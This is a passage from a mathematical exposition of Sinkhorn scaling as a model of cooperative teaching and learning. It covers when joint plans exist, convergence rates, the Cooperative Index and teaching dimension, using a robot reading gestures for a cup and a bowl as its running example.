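A positive diagonal pairs each datum with a different hypothesis that it fits, so it is a perfect code that M allows. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every nonnegative square table whose rows and columns sum to 1 is a weighted average of perfect codes. Scaling preserves zeros, so any code that appears in the limit must already be in M. Therefore, if M has no perfect code, it has no joint plan under uniform priors.

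For the converse, Yang and colleagues adapt Sinkhorn and Knopp's proof, which follows the product of the entries along one positive diagonal. After a row step, all n rows sum to 1, so the n column sums average 1. Their product is therefore at most 1, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The column step divides the diagonal's product by the product of the column sums, so the diagonal's product never falls. The same holds for row steps. In the cup and bowl example, the product along the main diagonal after each half-round is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and so on. Since no entry exceeds 1, the diagonal's product is also at most 1 and must converge. The product of the column sums then approaches 1, which is possible only if each sum approaches 1.

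Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the tables converge, but their argument shows only that the row and column sums do. The tables could keep changing even as their sums converge. Cross ratios rule this out because the product along every positive diagonal stays above its value after the first step. Any table that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to therefore has the cross ratios of M, and only one table with rows and columns summing to 1 has them.

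The same argument shows which entries stay positive in the limit. An entry on a positive diagonal can't shrink to zero, because it is at least as large as the product along that diagonal. Any entry that lies on no positive diagonal must be zero in the limit, because the limit is an average of perfect codes that are all zero there. If M has total support, every non-zero entry lies on some positive diagonal, so none shrinks to zero, and the limit is M with each row and each column multiplied by a fixed positive factor.

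We can test an entry by deleting its row and column and looking for a positive diagonal in what is left. With M = [1 1; 0 1], deleting the short reach and the bowl leaves only the long reach and the cup, whose entry is 0. If the woman used the short reach for the bowl, she would have no gesture left for the cup, so Sinkhorn scaling drives the entry for the short reach and the bowl to 0.

Wang and colleagues showed in 2018 that one can set such entries to zero at the start without changing the limit. In their example, M = [1 x 1; 0 1 0; 1 y 1], the modeller cannot measure x and y, which represent how well data 1 and 3 fit hypothesis 2. Datum 2 fits only hypothesis 2, so no positive diagonal can include x or y, and the limit is [1/2 0 1/2; 0 1 0; 1/2 0 1/2] whatever their values. The calculation reaches this limit after one round if x and y are set to zero, but only approaches it if either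 is positive.

### Tables of any shape

Most problems have different numbers of data and hypotheses. Yang and colleagues normalized rows and columns to 1, but a table with m rows and n columns can't satisfy both requirements when m and n differ, because its entries would have to add up to both m and n. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for two tables, L and T, which they call a stable pair if normalizing the columns of L gives T and normalizing the rows of T gives L. These conditions are the two Bayesian equations with uniform priors, so a stable pair is a fixed point.

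For a stable pair, let γ(h) be the column sums of L and ρ(d) the row sums of T. Then T(d|h) = L(h|d)/γ(h) and L(h|d) = T(d|h)/ρ(d), so ρ(d) γ(h) = 1 wherever the entry is positive. Two hypotheses with positive entries for the same datum must therefore have the same column sum. If we group the data and hypotheses linked by positive entries, the tables split into blocks with zeros outside them. In a block with u data and v hypotheses, the entries of L add up to u, so each column sums to u/v.

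Wang and colleagues proved that Sinkhorn scaling takes every table without zero rows or columns to a stable pair. As part of the proof, they construct a stable pair that is nonzero only where M is nonzero. They sort the data and hypotheses into groups, each containing either one datum with some hypotheses it fits or one hypothesis with some data that fit it. They then make a table with a one for each datum and hypothesis in the same group and zeros elsewhere. Normalizing the rows and the columns of this table gives the stable pair. A version of the rising-product argument shows that scaling can't shrink the entries of M to zero in the positions where this pair is nonzero.

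Suppose that a plate stands next to the cup. The short reach now fits the cup, the plate and the bowl, and the long reach still fits only the bowl, so M = [1 1 1; 0 0 1]. The limits are

L = [1/2 1/2 0; 0 0 1] and T = [1 1 0; 0 0 1].

One block contains the short reach with the cup and the plate, and the other contains the long reach with the bowl. The robot always recognizes a request for the bowl and has to guess between the other two objects.

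But this pair of plans doesn't come from a joint plan with uniform priors, because the woman would have to make the long reach half the time, and she wants the only object it fits a third of the time. In general, a stable pair comes from a joint plan with uniform priors only if every block has the same ratio of rows to columns as the whole table. Here the blocks have ratios of 1/2 and 1, and the whole table has a ratio of 2/3. Wang and colleagues overlooked this when they applied their theorem to optimal transport. They concluded that with uniform priors an optimal plan exists for any cost matrix, even one with infinite costs. The example with the plate is a counterexample, because using the long reach for the cup or the plate has infinite cost, which leaves no admissible plan.

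The theorem also covers square tables without a positive diagonal. For M = [1 0 0; 1 0 0; 1 1 1], where the first two data points fit only the first hypothesis, L converges to [1 0 0; 1 0 0; 0 1/2 1/2] and T to [1/2 0 0; 1/2 0 0; 0 1 1]. So L and T each converge without a positive diagonal, but a square table needs one for them to reach the same limit.

### Arbitrary priors

For a group I of data, let N(I) be the set of hypotheses that fit at least one of them, r(I) the total probability of the data in I, and c(N(I)) the total probability of those hypotheses. An admissible plan exists if and only if

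r(I) ≤ c(N(I)) for every group I.

The condition is necessary because all the probability in the rows of I has to go into the columns of N(I), and those columns hold only c(N(I)). It is also sufficient, by a generalization of Hall's marriage theorem that *Limit points of the iterative scaling procedure* (Aas, 2012) states in this form. If M has no zeros, N(I) contains every hypothesis, so the condition always holds. If M is square and the priors are uniform, the condition requires any k data to fit at least k hypotheses between them. By Hall's original theorem, this is equivalent to M having a positive diagonal.

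Equality matters too. If r(I) = c(N(I)), the data in I fill their columns completely and leave no room for any other datum. Any non-zero entries that M has in those columns outside the rows of I will vanish. All of M's non-zero entries therefore survive if and only if

r(I) = c(N(I)) occurs only when M(d,h) = 0 for every d outside I and every h in N(I).

This condition takes the place of total support when the table isn't square or the priors aren't uniform. The two conditions go back to M. V. Menon and Hans Schneider in 1969 and to Uriel Rothblum and Schneider two decades later. Martin Idel's *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form* (2016) collects the many equivalent versions.

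The proof of convergence generalizes the rising product. Let P be an admissible plan, and let K be the current table, with row sums ρ(d) and a total of 1. Rescaling the rows of K multiplies row d by r(d)/ρ(d), which lowers KL(P‖K) by

Σ r(d) log [r(d)/ρ(d)].

If P has the required row and column sums, each row step reduces KL(P‖K) by the divergence between the required row sums and the current ones, and column steps work the same way. Since KL(P‖K) can't fall below zero, the reductions must shrink to zero, and so must the gaps between the actual and required sums. In the square case with uniform priors, we can choose P to be a perfect code, and KL(P‖K) then falls exactly when the product of K's entries along the code's diagonal rises.

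Aas notes that these criteria can be checked without listing every group of data, of which there are more than a million when there are 20 data. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the group with the largest ratio r(I)/c(N(I)). The group of all data has a ratio of 1, so a joint plan exists exactly when no group has a ratio above 1. Wang and colleagues gave the difficulty of verifying the criteria as one reason for not building on them.

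### The cup and the bowl with three different priors

With M = [1 1; 0 1], we need to check only one inequality. The short reach fits both objects, so it cannot violate the condition. The long reach fits only the bowl, so the condition requires r(long) ≤ c(bowl). We fix r = (0.5, 0.5) and vary how often the woman wants each object.

| c (cup, bowl) | r(long) and c(bowl) | Joint plan | T | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
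| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.5 < 0.6 | [0.4 0.1; 0 0.5] | [1 1/6; 0 5/6] | [4/5 1/5; 0 1] |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 = 0.5 | [0.5 0; 0 0.5] | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 > 0.4 | none | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |

In the last row, the upper right entry of a joint plan would have to be c(bowl) − r(long) = −0.1, which no probability can be. Sinkhorn scaling nevertheless runs without any sign of trouble:

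| Round | After the row step | After the column step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.250 0.250; 0 0.500] | [0.600 0.133; 0 0.267] |
| 2 | [0.409 0.091; 0 0.500] | [0.600 0.062; 0 0.338] |
| 3 | [0.453 0.047; 0 0.500] | [0.600 0.034; 0 0.366] |
| Limit | [0.5 0; 0 0.5] | [0.6 0; 0 0.4] |

The joint tables end up alternating between two limits. Normalizing either the rows or the columns of each limit gives the identity matrix, so T and L both converge to it. In the limit, T and L satisfy both Bayesian equations and form a perfect code. The pair therefore has a fixed point of the two equations, consisting of a teaching plan and a learning plan, but it has no joint plan.

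The woman can't meet the quota of making the long reach half the time, because she wants the bowl only 40% of the time and never uses the long reach for the cup. Her communication with the robot doesn't suffer. Communication is worse in the first row of the table, where a joint plan does exist, because there she has to use the short reach for one in six of her requests for the bowl. We can therefore infer little about how well the pair understand each other from whether a joint plan exists.

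### When no joint plan exists

The behaviour in this example is typical. The Schrödinger problem is to minimize KL(P‖M) over plans P with the required sums. In *Convergence of the Sinkhorn algorithm when the Schrödinger problem has no solution*, Baradat and Ventre (2022) prove that, in general, the tables after the row steps always converge, as do the tables after the column steps, and that the two limits are equal exactly when an admissible plan exists.

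They also identified the limits. The row-step limit has row sums r and column sums as close to c, in divergence, as M's zeros permit. The column-step limit has column sums c and row sums as close to r as M's zeros permit. In the example, a table with row sums (0.5, 0.5) must have at least 0.5 in the bowl's column, so the closest its column sums can get to c = (0.6, 0.4) is (0.5, 0.5). A table with column sums (0.6, 0.4) can have at most 0.4 in the row of the long reach, so the closest its row sums can get to r is (0.6, 0.4).

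Rescaling either limit gives the other, so the corresponding T and L satisfy both equations for any priors. The theorem on stable pairs is the special case in which every required sum is 1. In 2012, Aas described the convergence to two limits as known, citing a 2004 textbook by Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields.

Wang and colleagues claim in the 2019 paper to "theoretically guarantee the existence" of an optimal communication plan. They allow M to have zeros and the priors to be arbitrary, and they state no inequality in the main text that these must satisfy. They later describe the plan as the table closest to M, provided that the limit exists. The guarantee holds for the conditional plans T and L, but for the joint plan it requires either a positive M or the inequalities above. Without a joint plan, the optimality results of the previous section don't apply. In the example with c = (0.6, 0.4),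 the perfect code doesn't minimize the transport cost for the stated priors, because no plan meets them.

Aas's method can also find the two limits without waiting for the iteration. It finds the group of data I with the largest ratio r(I)/c(N(I)), choosing the biggest group if there is a tie, and combines it with N(I) to form a block. It then removes the block and repeats the search on what remains. Blocks split further wherever equality holds inside them. In the example, the long reach has the largest ratio, 0.5/0.4, so it forms a block with the bowl, and the short reach is left with the cup. Entries outside the blocks, like the one for the short reach and the bowl, vanish in both limits. *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (2016) likewise shows that deleting these entries beforehand leaves both limits unchanged.

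The algorithm in the first section needs a small change for such cases. It stops only when the row sums match r, so without a joint plan it would run forever. The implementation in *Inferring Dynamic Networks from Marginals with Iterative Proportional Fitting* (2024) also compares each table with the one from two half-rounds earlier. If the last two tables both pass this comparison but differ from each other, it reports an oscillation. This test can give false alarms when convergence is slow. In the original example with uniform priors and a tolerance of one in a million, it would report an oscillation after about 700 rounds, although a joint plan exists. At that point successive row-step tables differ by less than the tolerance, while the row-step and column-step tables still differ by about 0.0007. Checking the inequalities first is safer.

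Infeasible priors can occur in practice. Baradat and Ventre came to the problem from cell biology, where researchers want to know how the amounts of RNA in cells change between two times. Measuring a cell destroys it, so they know the distribution at each time but not how any individual cell changed, and they look for the joint table closest to a theoretical model. A realistic model rules out some changes, because RNA decays at a limited rate. A small sampling error can then leave no admissible table. The same can happen to someone who estimates r and c from separate records of a teacher's behaviour. For a pair who use the perfect code, r(long) exactly equals c(bowl), so sampling error will violate the inequality about half the time. If both priors come from the same record, and that record has no entries where M is zero, the problem can't arise, because the table of recorded frequencies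 is admissible.

A modeller who still wants a single joint table can replace both requirements with penalties, as in unbalanced optimal transport. Baradat and Ventre proved that, as equal penalties on the row and column sums grow, the solution approaches the entry-by-entry geometric mean of the two limits. In the example, this gives √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.548 for the short reach and the cup and √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.447 for the long reach and the bowl. Rescaling the entries to add up to 1 gives about 0.55 and 0.45, which splits the error between the two priors.

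Replacing the zero in M with a small positive number ε also guarantees a joint plan, but it changes the answer. The long reach must have total probability 0.5, and requests for the bowl can supply at most 0.4, so at least 0.1 must come from requests for the cup. As ε shrinks, the joint plan approaches [0.5 0; 0.1 0.4]. However small ε is, the woman makes the long reach for at least one in six requests for the cup, and the robot can be at most 80% sure that a long reach means the bowl. With an exact zero, the same priors give a perfect code. If the inequality fails, the modeller should first ask whether the teacher has to meet the quota r, because with a tiny entry in M she will meet it by using gestures that hardly fit.

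## How many iterations are needed

Even when a joint plan exists, the calculation may need anything from a few rounds to hundreds of thousands to get near it. A round here means a row step followed by a column step. Several of the papers below count each step separately, which doubles the numbers. Each step is a normalization and adds one level of mutual reasoning, so the number of rounds indicates how deeply a teacher and learner would have to reason to get near the fixed point. If eight rounds are enough, a pair who reason sixteen levels deep behave almost exactly as the fixed point predicts, but if it takes half a million, nobody could reach the fixed point by explicit recursion.

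### Tables without zeros

Suppose we run the calculation twice on the same table M, starting from different column factors v and v′. Hilbert's projective metric measures how far apart the two runs are:

d(v,v′) = log [max_h v(h)/v′(h)] − log [min_h v(h)/v′(h)]

It ignores any factor common to all columns, since such a factor makes no difference to the plans. The row step first adds up M(d,h)v(h) along each row. For a given datum, the ratio of the two runs' sums is a weighted average of the ratios v(h)/v′(h), and averages of a set of numbers lie closer together than the numbers themselves. The step then takes reciprocals and multiplies by r(d), neither of which changes the distance. If M has no zeros, every average includes every ratio, and the distance shrinks at least by the factor

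κ = (√θ − 1) / (√θ + 1)

where θ is the largest cross ratio in any two-by-two part of M. The column step shrinks it by the same factor. If v′ holds the factors of the limit, the distance to the limit therefore falls at least by κ² in every round, wherever the calculation starts. Joel Franklin and Jens Lorenz published this analysis in 1989. For the graded gestures, M = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6] has θ = 6, so κ is 0.42 and κ² is about 0.18.

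In larger tables κ can be far too pessimistic, because it depends only on the most extreme cross ratio. *The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm* (Knight, 2008) gives the exact eventual rate of convergence for square tables with uniform priors. Let B be the limit, with rows and columns that sum to 1, and suppose the column factors still have small relative errors x(h). The sum of row d is then off by a weighted average of these errors, Σ_h B(d,h) x(h). The row step corrects for this average and the column step averages again, this time over rows, so one round turns the errors into BᵀBx, where Bᵀ is the transpose of B. An error shared by all columns is harmless, and the slowest of the others to shrink is multiplied each round by s₂², the square of B's second largest singular value. Knight's result requires M to be fully indecomposable, which means that any k data, for k smaller than n, together fit at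 least k + 1 hypotheses.

For the limit [0.71 0.29; 0.29 0.71], the only error that matters is x = (1, −1). One averaging multiplies it by 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and two multiply it by 0.42² ≈ 0.18. In the actual calculation, the error shrinks by about this factor each round. After the row step, the column sums of the joint table miss their targets by a total of 0.083 in the first round, 0.015 in the second and 0.0026 in the third. The total falls below one millionth in the eighth round. The eventual rate equals the Hilbert bound here because p/(1−p) = √θ in a two-by-two limit with uniform priors.

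### Accurate codes take longer

Raising λ turns the cross ratio into 6^λ, and the rate worsens accordingly.

| λ | Chance that the robot picks the right object | Factor per round | Rounds until the gap is below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.177 | 8 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.510 | 19 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.895 | 97 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 0.997 | 2,475 |

The second and third columns are related, and the calculation is slowest for pairs who understand each other well. With uniform priors, the chance of success is (1/n) Σ B(d,h)², which equals the sum of the squared singular values of B divided by n. The largest singular value is 1, so with two hypotheses the chance of success is exactly (1 + s₂²)/2. With n hypotheses and a chance of success q, s₂² must be at least (nq − 1)/(n − 1). A pair who convey ten hypotheses with 95% success therefore have a factor s₂² of at least 0.94, and each further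 decimal digit takes about forty rounds.

The slow rate in the last row of the table can matter less than it appears to. At λ = 8 the gap is already 0.004 after the first row step, because a literal robot with such sharp preferences reads both gestures almost without error. The remaining rounds refine small probabilities, such as the chance that the robot takes a short reach to mean the bowl, which falls from 0.0039 to 0.0008.

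### When an entry has to vanish

In the cup and bowl example, M = [1 1; 0 1] with uniform priors, and the entry for the short reach and the bowl has to shrink to zero. The limit is the identity matrix, whose second singular value is 1, so by Knight's analysis the decay is not geometric. The entry takes the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as in the first section. Each step divides it by a sum that exceeds 1 only by the entry itself, so the correction weakens as the entry shrinks, and it takes about 500,000 rounds for the entry to fall to one in a million. Knight points out that the scaling factors themselves diverge in examples of this form, since no finite factors can turn a positive entry into zero.

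This slow decay is typical. Once any entry has to vanish, the gap cannot fall faster than a constant divided by k, the number of steps. For years the best upper bound was of order 1/√k. Guillaume Wang improved this to (log k)/k, and then removed the logarithm in *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis* (Wang, 2026). The theorem covers tables of any shape and any priors, provided that a joint plan exists. For large enough k,

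gap after k steps ≤ (constant/k) × [1 + λ log(largest entry of M / smallest non-zero entry of M)]

where the constant depends only on the priors and the positions of the zeros.

The proof tracks V, the divergence KL(P‖K) of the current table K from the joint plan P. As the previous section showed, each step reduces V by the divergence between the required and the actual sums, which by a standard inequality is at least half the square of the gap. Wang shows that once the surviving entries have reached half their final size, V is at most A times the gap, for some constant A. V therefore falls by at least V²/(2A²) per step, so it shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1/k. For the cup and the bowl, Wang's formula gives an A of about 3.3 and a bound on the gap of roughly 18.5/k for large k, whereas the true gap is 1/(k+1). Wang writes that ChatGPT supplied all the key ideas of the proof in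 some form, and takes responsibility for the result.

Convergence is still slow if a zero is replaced with a tiny positive entry. If we change the zero in [1 1; 0 1] to 0.0001, the error eventually shrinks geometrically, but with a factor of only 0.96 per round. For the first few dozen rounds, the results are hard to distinguish from those with an exact zero.

### Guarantees for larger tables

The theorems so far don't show which large tables converge quickly. Kun He (2025), in *Phase Transition of the Sinkhorn-Knopp Algorithm*, showed that for n × n tables with uniform priors, this depends on density. After M is divided by its largest entry, the density γ is the share of entries that reach a fixed threshold ρ, taken in the row or column where that share is smallest. If γ is above 1/2, the number of steps needed for an error of ε grows only like log n + log(1/ε). For every γ below 1/2, some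 tables need on the order of n/ε steps. When every datum fits more than half of the hypotheses well, any two data share a hypothesis they both fit well, so no group of data can become cut off from the rest. The cup and bowl table has a density of exactly 1/2.

He also proved that nearly all tables with randomly chosen, bounded entries are dense. But teachers' tables aren't random. Teachers want data that rule out most of the hypotheses, and a table full of such data has a density below 1/2. The theorem doesn't cover these tables, although scaling may still be fast for many of them.

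Kun He's *Dimension-Free Sinkhorn for Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the result to other shapes and priors. Each datum has a total, the prior probability of all the hypotheses it fits well, and each hypothesis has a corresponding total over the data. If the smallest datum total and the smallest hypothesis total add up to more than 1 by a fixed margin, the logarithmic bound holds, however extreme the remaining entries are. Multiplying the rows of M by r and the columns by c before starting also removes the log n term. The first row step cancels the row factors, so only the column factors matter. Yang and colleagues' version of the algorithm already includes them, which gives it a computational advantage over starting directly with the row step.

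These bounds describe how the number of steps grows, but they are too loose to predict the actual number. One of them contains the factor 1/ρ¹⁴. In the graded example, ρ has to be 1/4, so this factor is about 268 million, although the calculation takes only eight rounds.

*Global Sinkhorn Convergence and Spectral Stability of Matrix Scaling* (He, 2026) gives a more practical guarantee. It assumes a square table with uniform priors that finite factors can scale to its limit B, and an s₂ below 1. Let g = 1 − s₂², and let D measure how large the logarithms of the scaling factors must be to get from the row-normalized M to B. The required number of rounds is at most

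(2/g) × [8D + log(16n³/ε²)]

rounded up, where ε is the total error when each row sums to 1. The proof tracks the spread of the column factors still to be applied, and shows that a suitable measure of this spread shrinks at least by the factor (1 + s₂⁴)/2 in every round, including the early ones that Knight's analysis leaves out. For the graded gestures and a gap of one in a million, the formula gives 78 rounds where eight suffice. At λ = 8 it gives about 24,400 where 2,475 suffice. Being ten times too cautious is acceptable for planning a computation. The term D is also unavoidable, since He constructs positive tables with g fixed at 1/2 that need a number of steps proportional to n.

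Computing g requires knowing B, so He adds a test that uses only the input. The test normalizes the rows of M, then divides each column by the square root of its sum. K is the ratio of the largest to the smallest of these column sums. If √K times the second singular value of the resulting matrix is below 1, finite scaling factors exist and D grows at most like log n for a fixed margin. The graded gestures pass with a score of 0.45. The cup and the bowl score exactly 1, and they must fail because their scaling factors diverge.

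### Large λ

As λ grows, the worst-case geometric factor approaches 1 exponentially fast, an effect visible in the table above. According to *Effective dynamics of the Sinkhorn algorithm in the regime of low entropy regularization* (Wang, 2026), for tables without zeros, the gap after a number of steps proportional to λ is of order 1/√λ, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the costs and priors. Earlier analyses suggested that comparable progress on the transport problem takes a number of steps proportional to λ². Sinkhorn scaling can thus reach a roughly correct plan fairly quickly even when λ is large, though an accurate one may still take very long.

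In an experiment with a random five-by-six cost table and λ = 200, Guillaume Wang found that the plans stay almost constant for many Sinkhorn iterations, then change abruptly and settle again. Between these changes, the logarithms of the scaling factors move in nearly straight lines, and Wang proves that this pattern becomes exact as λ goes to infinity. A very greedy teacher and learner may therefore keep the same plans over many levels of reasoning without having reached the fixed point.

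### Running the calculation

Sinkhorn scaling converges faster if the entries that will vanish are removed first. For a square table with uniform priors, a single positive diagonal is enough to identify them. An arrow runs from one datum to another whenever the first also fits the hypothesis that the diagonal pairs with the second. An entry outside the diagonal survives only if its arrow is part of a closed loop. If the diagonal pairs the short reach with the cup and the long reach with the bowl, there is an arrow from short to long but none back, so the entry for the short reach and the bowl can be removed. Wang and colleagues note that removal makes the convergence geometric. In this example, it gives the answer immediately instead of after 500,000 rounds. For other shapes and priors, the equality condition from the previous section identifies the entries to remove.

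However, removal changes the intermediate tables. A literal robot with the reduced table would already take the short reach to mean the cup, so modeling a pair who stop after two or three levels requires the original table.

The stopping rule in the first section checks only the row sums, which is enough because the column sums are exact after a column step. The mismatch in the row sums, measured as a divergence, never rises from one round to the next. Checking whether the table has stopped changing is less reliable, because it can end the calculation on one of Wang's plateaus. The tolerance should be well below the smallest probability of interest. At λ = 8, a tolerance of 0.01 would stop the calculation at the first table, where the chance of misreading a short reach is five times its final value.

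With a large λ, the numbers exp(−λC) can become too small for a computer to represent. It then stores them as zeros, and false zeros can change the answer or leave no joint plan. The remedy is to store the logarithms a(d) = log u(d) and b(h) = log v(h) and to update them directly:

a(d) = log r(d) − log Σ_h exp[b(h) − λC(d,h)]

b(h) = log c(h) − log Σ_d exp[a(d) − λC(d,h)]

Subtracting the largest exponent in each sum before exponentiating, then adding it back outside the logarithm, ensures that at least one term equals 1. One can also start with a small λ and raise it in stages, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Kun He reports that other researchers have proved exponential convergence for a schedule of this kind. When λ doubles, a and b in the joint plan exp[a(d) + b(h) − λC(d,h)] should double too, since they grow roughly in proportion to λ.

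## Predicting how well the pair will communicate

Once we have the plans, we can work out how often the learner infers what the teacher meant. The chance of success for a hypothesis h is T(d|h) times L(h|d), added up over the data. Yang and colleagues average this over the n hypotheses and call the result the Transmission Index:

TI(L,T) = (1/n) Σ_h Σ_d L(h|d) T(d|h)

The index works for any pair of plans, including plans that don't match. If the woman uses the short reach for the cup and the long reach for the bowl, TI is 1 when the robot reads the gestures the same way, 0 when it reads them in reverse, and 1/2 when it guesses. The Cooperative Index, CI(M), is the Transmission Index of the plans that Sinkhorn scaling reaches from M. (In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues use the second name for both.)

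CI is the success rate of a learner who draws a hypothesis at random from her learning plan. For the graded gestures it is 0.588, but a robot that always chose the more likely object would be right 71% of the time. CI also weights every hypothesis equally, even if the teacher means some more often than others. For the cup and the bowl with r = (0.5, 0.5) and c = (0.4, 0.6), CI is 0.833, but the pair succeeds 84% of the time. From here on, both priors are uniform unless stated otherwise.

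### Where the gain comes from

Mutual reasoning helps enormously in one of the two standard examples and hardly at all in the other.

| Teacher and learner | TI for [1 1; 0 1] | TI for [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6] |
|---|---|---|
| Both literal | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| One-step teacher, literal learner | 0.667 | 0.587 |
| Fixed point (CI) | 1 | 0.588 |

For the cup and the bowl, the index after k rounds is 1 − 1/(2k+1), so it rises from 2/3 to 4/5 to 6/7 and approaches 1. With the graded gestures, a literal pair already does almost as well as a pair that reasons for any number of rounds.

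The cross ratio θ explains the difference. A two-by-two limit has the form [p 1−p; 1−p p] with p/(1−p) = √θ, so

CI = p² + (1−p)² = (1 + θ) / (1 + √θ)²

With θ = 6, CI is 0.588, and θ has to reach about 39,000 before CI reaches 0.99. In the cup and bowl table, the zero makes the cross ratio infinite, so the large gain comes entirely from the pattern of zeros. A very small entry has nearly the same effect. Replacing the zero with 0.0001 gives a CI of 0.98, although a literal pair would still score only about 0.625. Replacing it with 0.01 gives a CI of 0.83.

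### When communication is perfect

Yang and colleagues proved a representation theorem that identifies the tables with a CI of 1. For a square M with at least one positive diagonal, the following statements are equivalent:

- CI(M) = 1.
- M has exactly one positive diagonal.
- One can reorder the rows and columns of M so that it is triangular, with positive entries on the main diagonal and only zeros below it.

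The first two are equivalent because both hold exactly when the limit B is a perfect code. CI, the chance of success, is the sum of the squared entries of B, divided by n. The entries themselves add up to n, and squaring a number strictly between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so CI equals 1 only if every entry is 0 or 1, which makes B a perfect code. Scaling keeps every entry that lies on a positive diagonal and drives the others to zero. So if M has only one positive diagonal, B is the corresponding code, and if M has more, B has too many positive entries to be a code.

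In a triangular table, the first column's only non-zero entry is in the first row, so every positive diagonal has to use that entry. With the first row taken, the second column has to use the second row, and so on, which leaves a single diagonal. Yang and colleagues prove the converse by induction on the size of the table, but the arrows from the previous section give a shorter proof. An arrow runs from one datum to another if the first also fits the second's hypothesis. If some arrows formed a closed loop, we could match each datum in the loop with the next one's hypothesis and get a second positive diagonal. Without loops, we can list the data so that every arrow points forward, and in that order M is triangular.

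The last datum in the list fits only its own hypothesis, so its meaning is certain. That leaves only one hypothesis for the datum before it, and the rest of the list can be worked out the same way, from the bottom up. Wang and colleagues give an everyday example with number words, in which a speaker looks at three apples and says how many are red. If "two" literally means "at least two", then "three" fits one number, "two" fits two, and so on, which makes a triangular four-by-four table. At the fixed point, each word means exactly its number and CI is 1. A one-step speaker and a listener who responds to that speaker reach a CI of only 0.5.

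The theorem depends on the uniform priors. If the woman makes the long reach only a quarter of the time, the cup and bowl table has a CI of 2/3 even though it is triangular. A joint plan for a square table can be a perfect code only if each datum has the same prior probability as the hypothesis it stands for.

The number of data also limits success. Each row of L sums to 1, so each datum contributes at most 1 to the double sum in TI, and with m data TI can't exceed m/n. With two gestures for three objects, the pair can't succeed more than two-thirds of the time on average. In the earlier example with the cup, the plate and the bowl, CI is exactly 2/3.

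### Estimating the index without scaling

Wang and colleagues (2018) point out that tables with the same cross ratios have the same Sinkhorn limit, and therefore the same CI. The tables [3 2 1; 0 1 1; 1 0 1] and [9 20 6; 0 5 3; 2 0 4] from the first section both have a CI of about 0.47. A literal pair's score can differ between such tables. In the cup and bowl example, two literal agents score 0.625 under weak sampling and 0.667 under strong sampling, while CI is 1 for both.

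The 2018 paper also gives three lower bounds for square tables with at least one positive diagonal:

CI ≥ 1/n

CI ≥ 1/d

CI ≥ 1/(η − 2n + τ + 1)

where d is the number of positive diagonals, η is the number of non-zero entries, and τ is the number of indecomposable components. To find the components, reorder the rows and columns so that M splits into as many square blocks as possible along the main diagonal, with only zeros on one side of the blocks. Then τ is the number of blocks.

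The first bound holds because the entries of B average 1/n, so their squares average at least 1/n². The bound, 1/n, is the success rate of a learner who guesses at random, so a pair at the fixed point never does worse than guessing. This baseline matters when comparing tables of different sizes, since a CI of 0.5 is no better than guessing with two hypotheses but much better with a hundred.

The second bound follows from writing B as a weighted average of perfect codes. If the teacher and learner each draw a code at random, independently and with these weights, CI is exactly their chance of success. They are certain to succeed if they draw the same code, and the probability of that is the sum of the squared weights. With d codes, this sum is at least 1/d, so CI is also at least 1/d.

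Counting the positive diagonals takes too long in large tables, since even a ten-by-ten table without zeros has 3,628,800 of them. The third bound avoids this count by using Richard Brualdi's theorem that B is an average of at most η − 2n + τ + 1 codes, where η and τ are counted in B. Counting them in M instead can only weaken the bound, because M has the same number of components and at least as many non-zero entries.

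For example, the table [1 x 1; 0 1 0; 1 y 1] has the limit [1/2 0 1/2; 0 1 0; 1/2 0 1/2], so its CI is (4 × 1/4 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The size of the table gives a lower bound of 1/3, and its two positive diagonals give 1/2. If x and y are zero, η is 5 and τ is 2, so the third bound is also 1/2. If both are positive, η is 7 and the third bound falls to 1/4, which is lower than the 1/3 expected from guessing. It is therefore better to delete the entries that will vanish in the limit before counting.

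The second and third bounds are exact for the table [1 1 0; 0 1 1; 1 0 1]. This table contains two codes, which have equal weights and share no datum–hypothesis pair. The teacher and learner therefore succeed only when they draw the same code, which happens half the time, so CI is 1/2.

However, these bounds add little for most tables. The third can improve on 1/n only if M has fewer than three non-zero entries per row on average. Wang and colleagues illustrate the third bound with a five-by-five table that has 13 non-zero entries, two components and 12 positive diagonals. It gives 1/6, which is higher than the 1/12 from counting diagonals but lower than the 1/5 from the simplest bound, 1/n.

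None of the three uses the sizes of the entries, so they can't tell a nearly perfect table without zeros from a useless one. The rising product from the section on existence fills some of this gap. After the first row step, multiply the entries of L along any positive diagonal and call the product π. The product never falls in later steps, and by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means

CI ≥ π^(2/n)

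For the graded gestures, this gives 0.5 at λ = 1, which is no better than guessing. At λ = 4, it gives 0.93 after a single normalization, close to the true value of 0.95.

### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

Learning theory has an older measure of how hard a hypothesis is to teach, called the teaching dimension. The teacher shows labelled examples, and the learner discards every hypothesis that contradicts them. A teaching set for h is a data set that fits h and no other hypothesis. The teaching dimension of h is the size of its smallest teaching set, or infinity if h has none. It measures how much data the pair needs to be certain of success, whereas TI measures how often the pair succeeds with the data they have.

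For square tables of zeros and ones, Yang and colleagues show that the average teaching dimension is finite exactly when two literal agents score a TI of 1, which happens only if the table is already a perfect code. A triangular table with extra non-zero entries starts with an infinite average teaching dimension. At the fixed point those entries are zero, so every hypothesis has its own datum and the average is finite.

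In a task that illustrates the role of the available data, a learner has to find a threshold of 1, 2 or 3. Numbers below the threshold are labeled negative and the rest positive. The teacher shows one negative and one positive example from the numbers 0 to 3.

| Data set | Thresholds that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 negative, 1 positive | 1 |
| 0 negative, 2 positive | 1, 2 |
| 0 negative, 3 positive | 1, 2, 3 |
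| 1 negative, 2 positive | 2 |
| 1 negative, 3 positive | 2, 3 |
| 2 negative, 3 positive | 3 |

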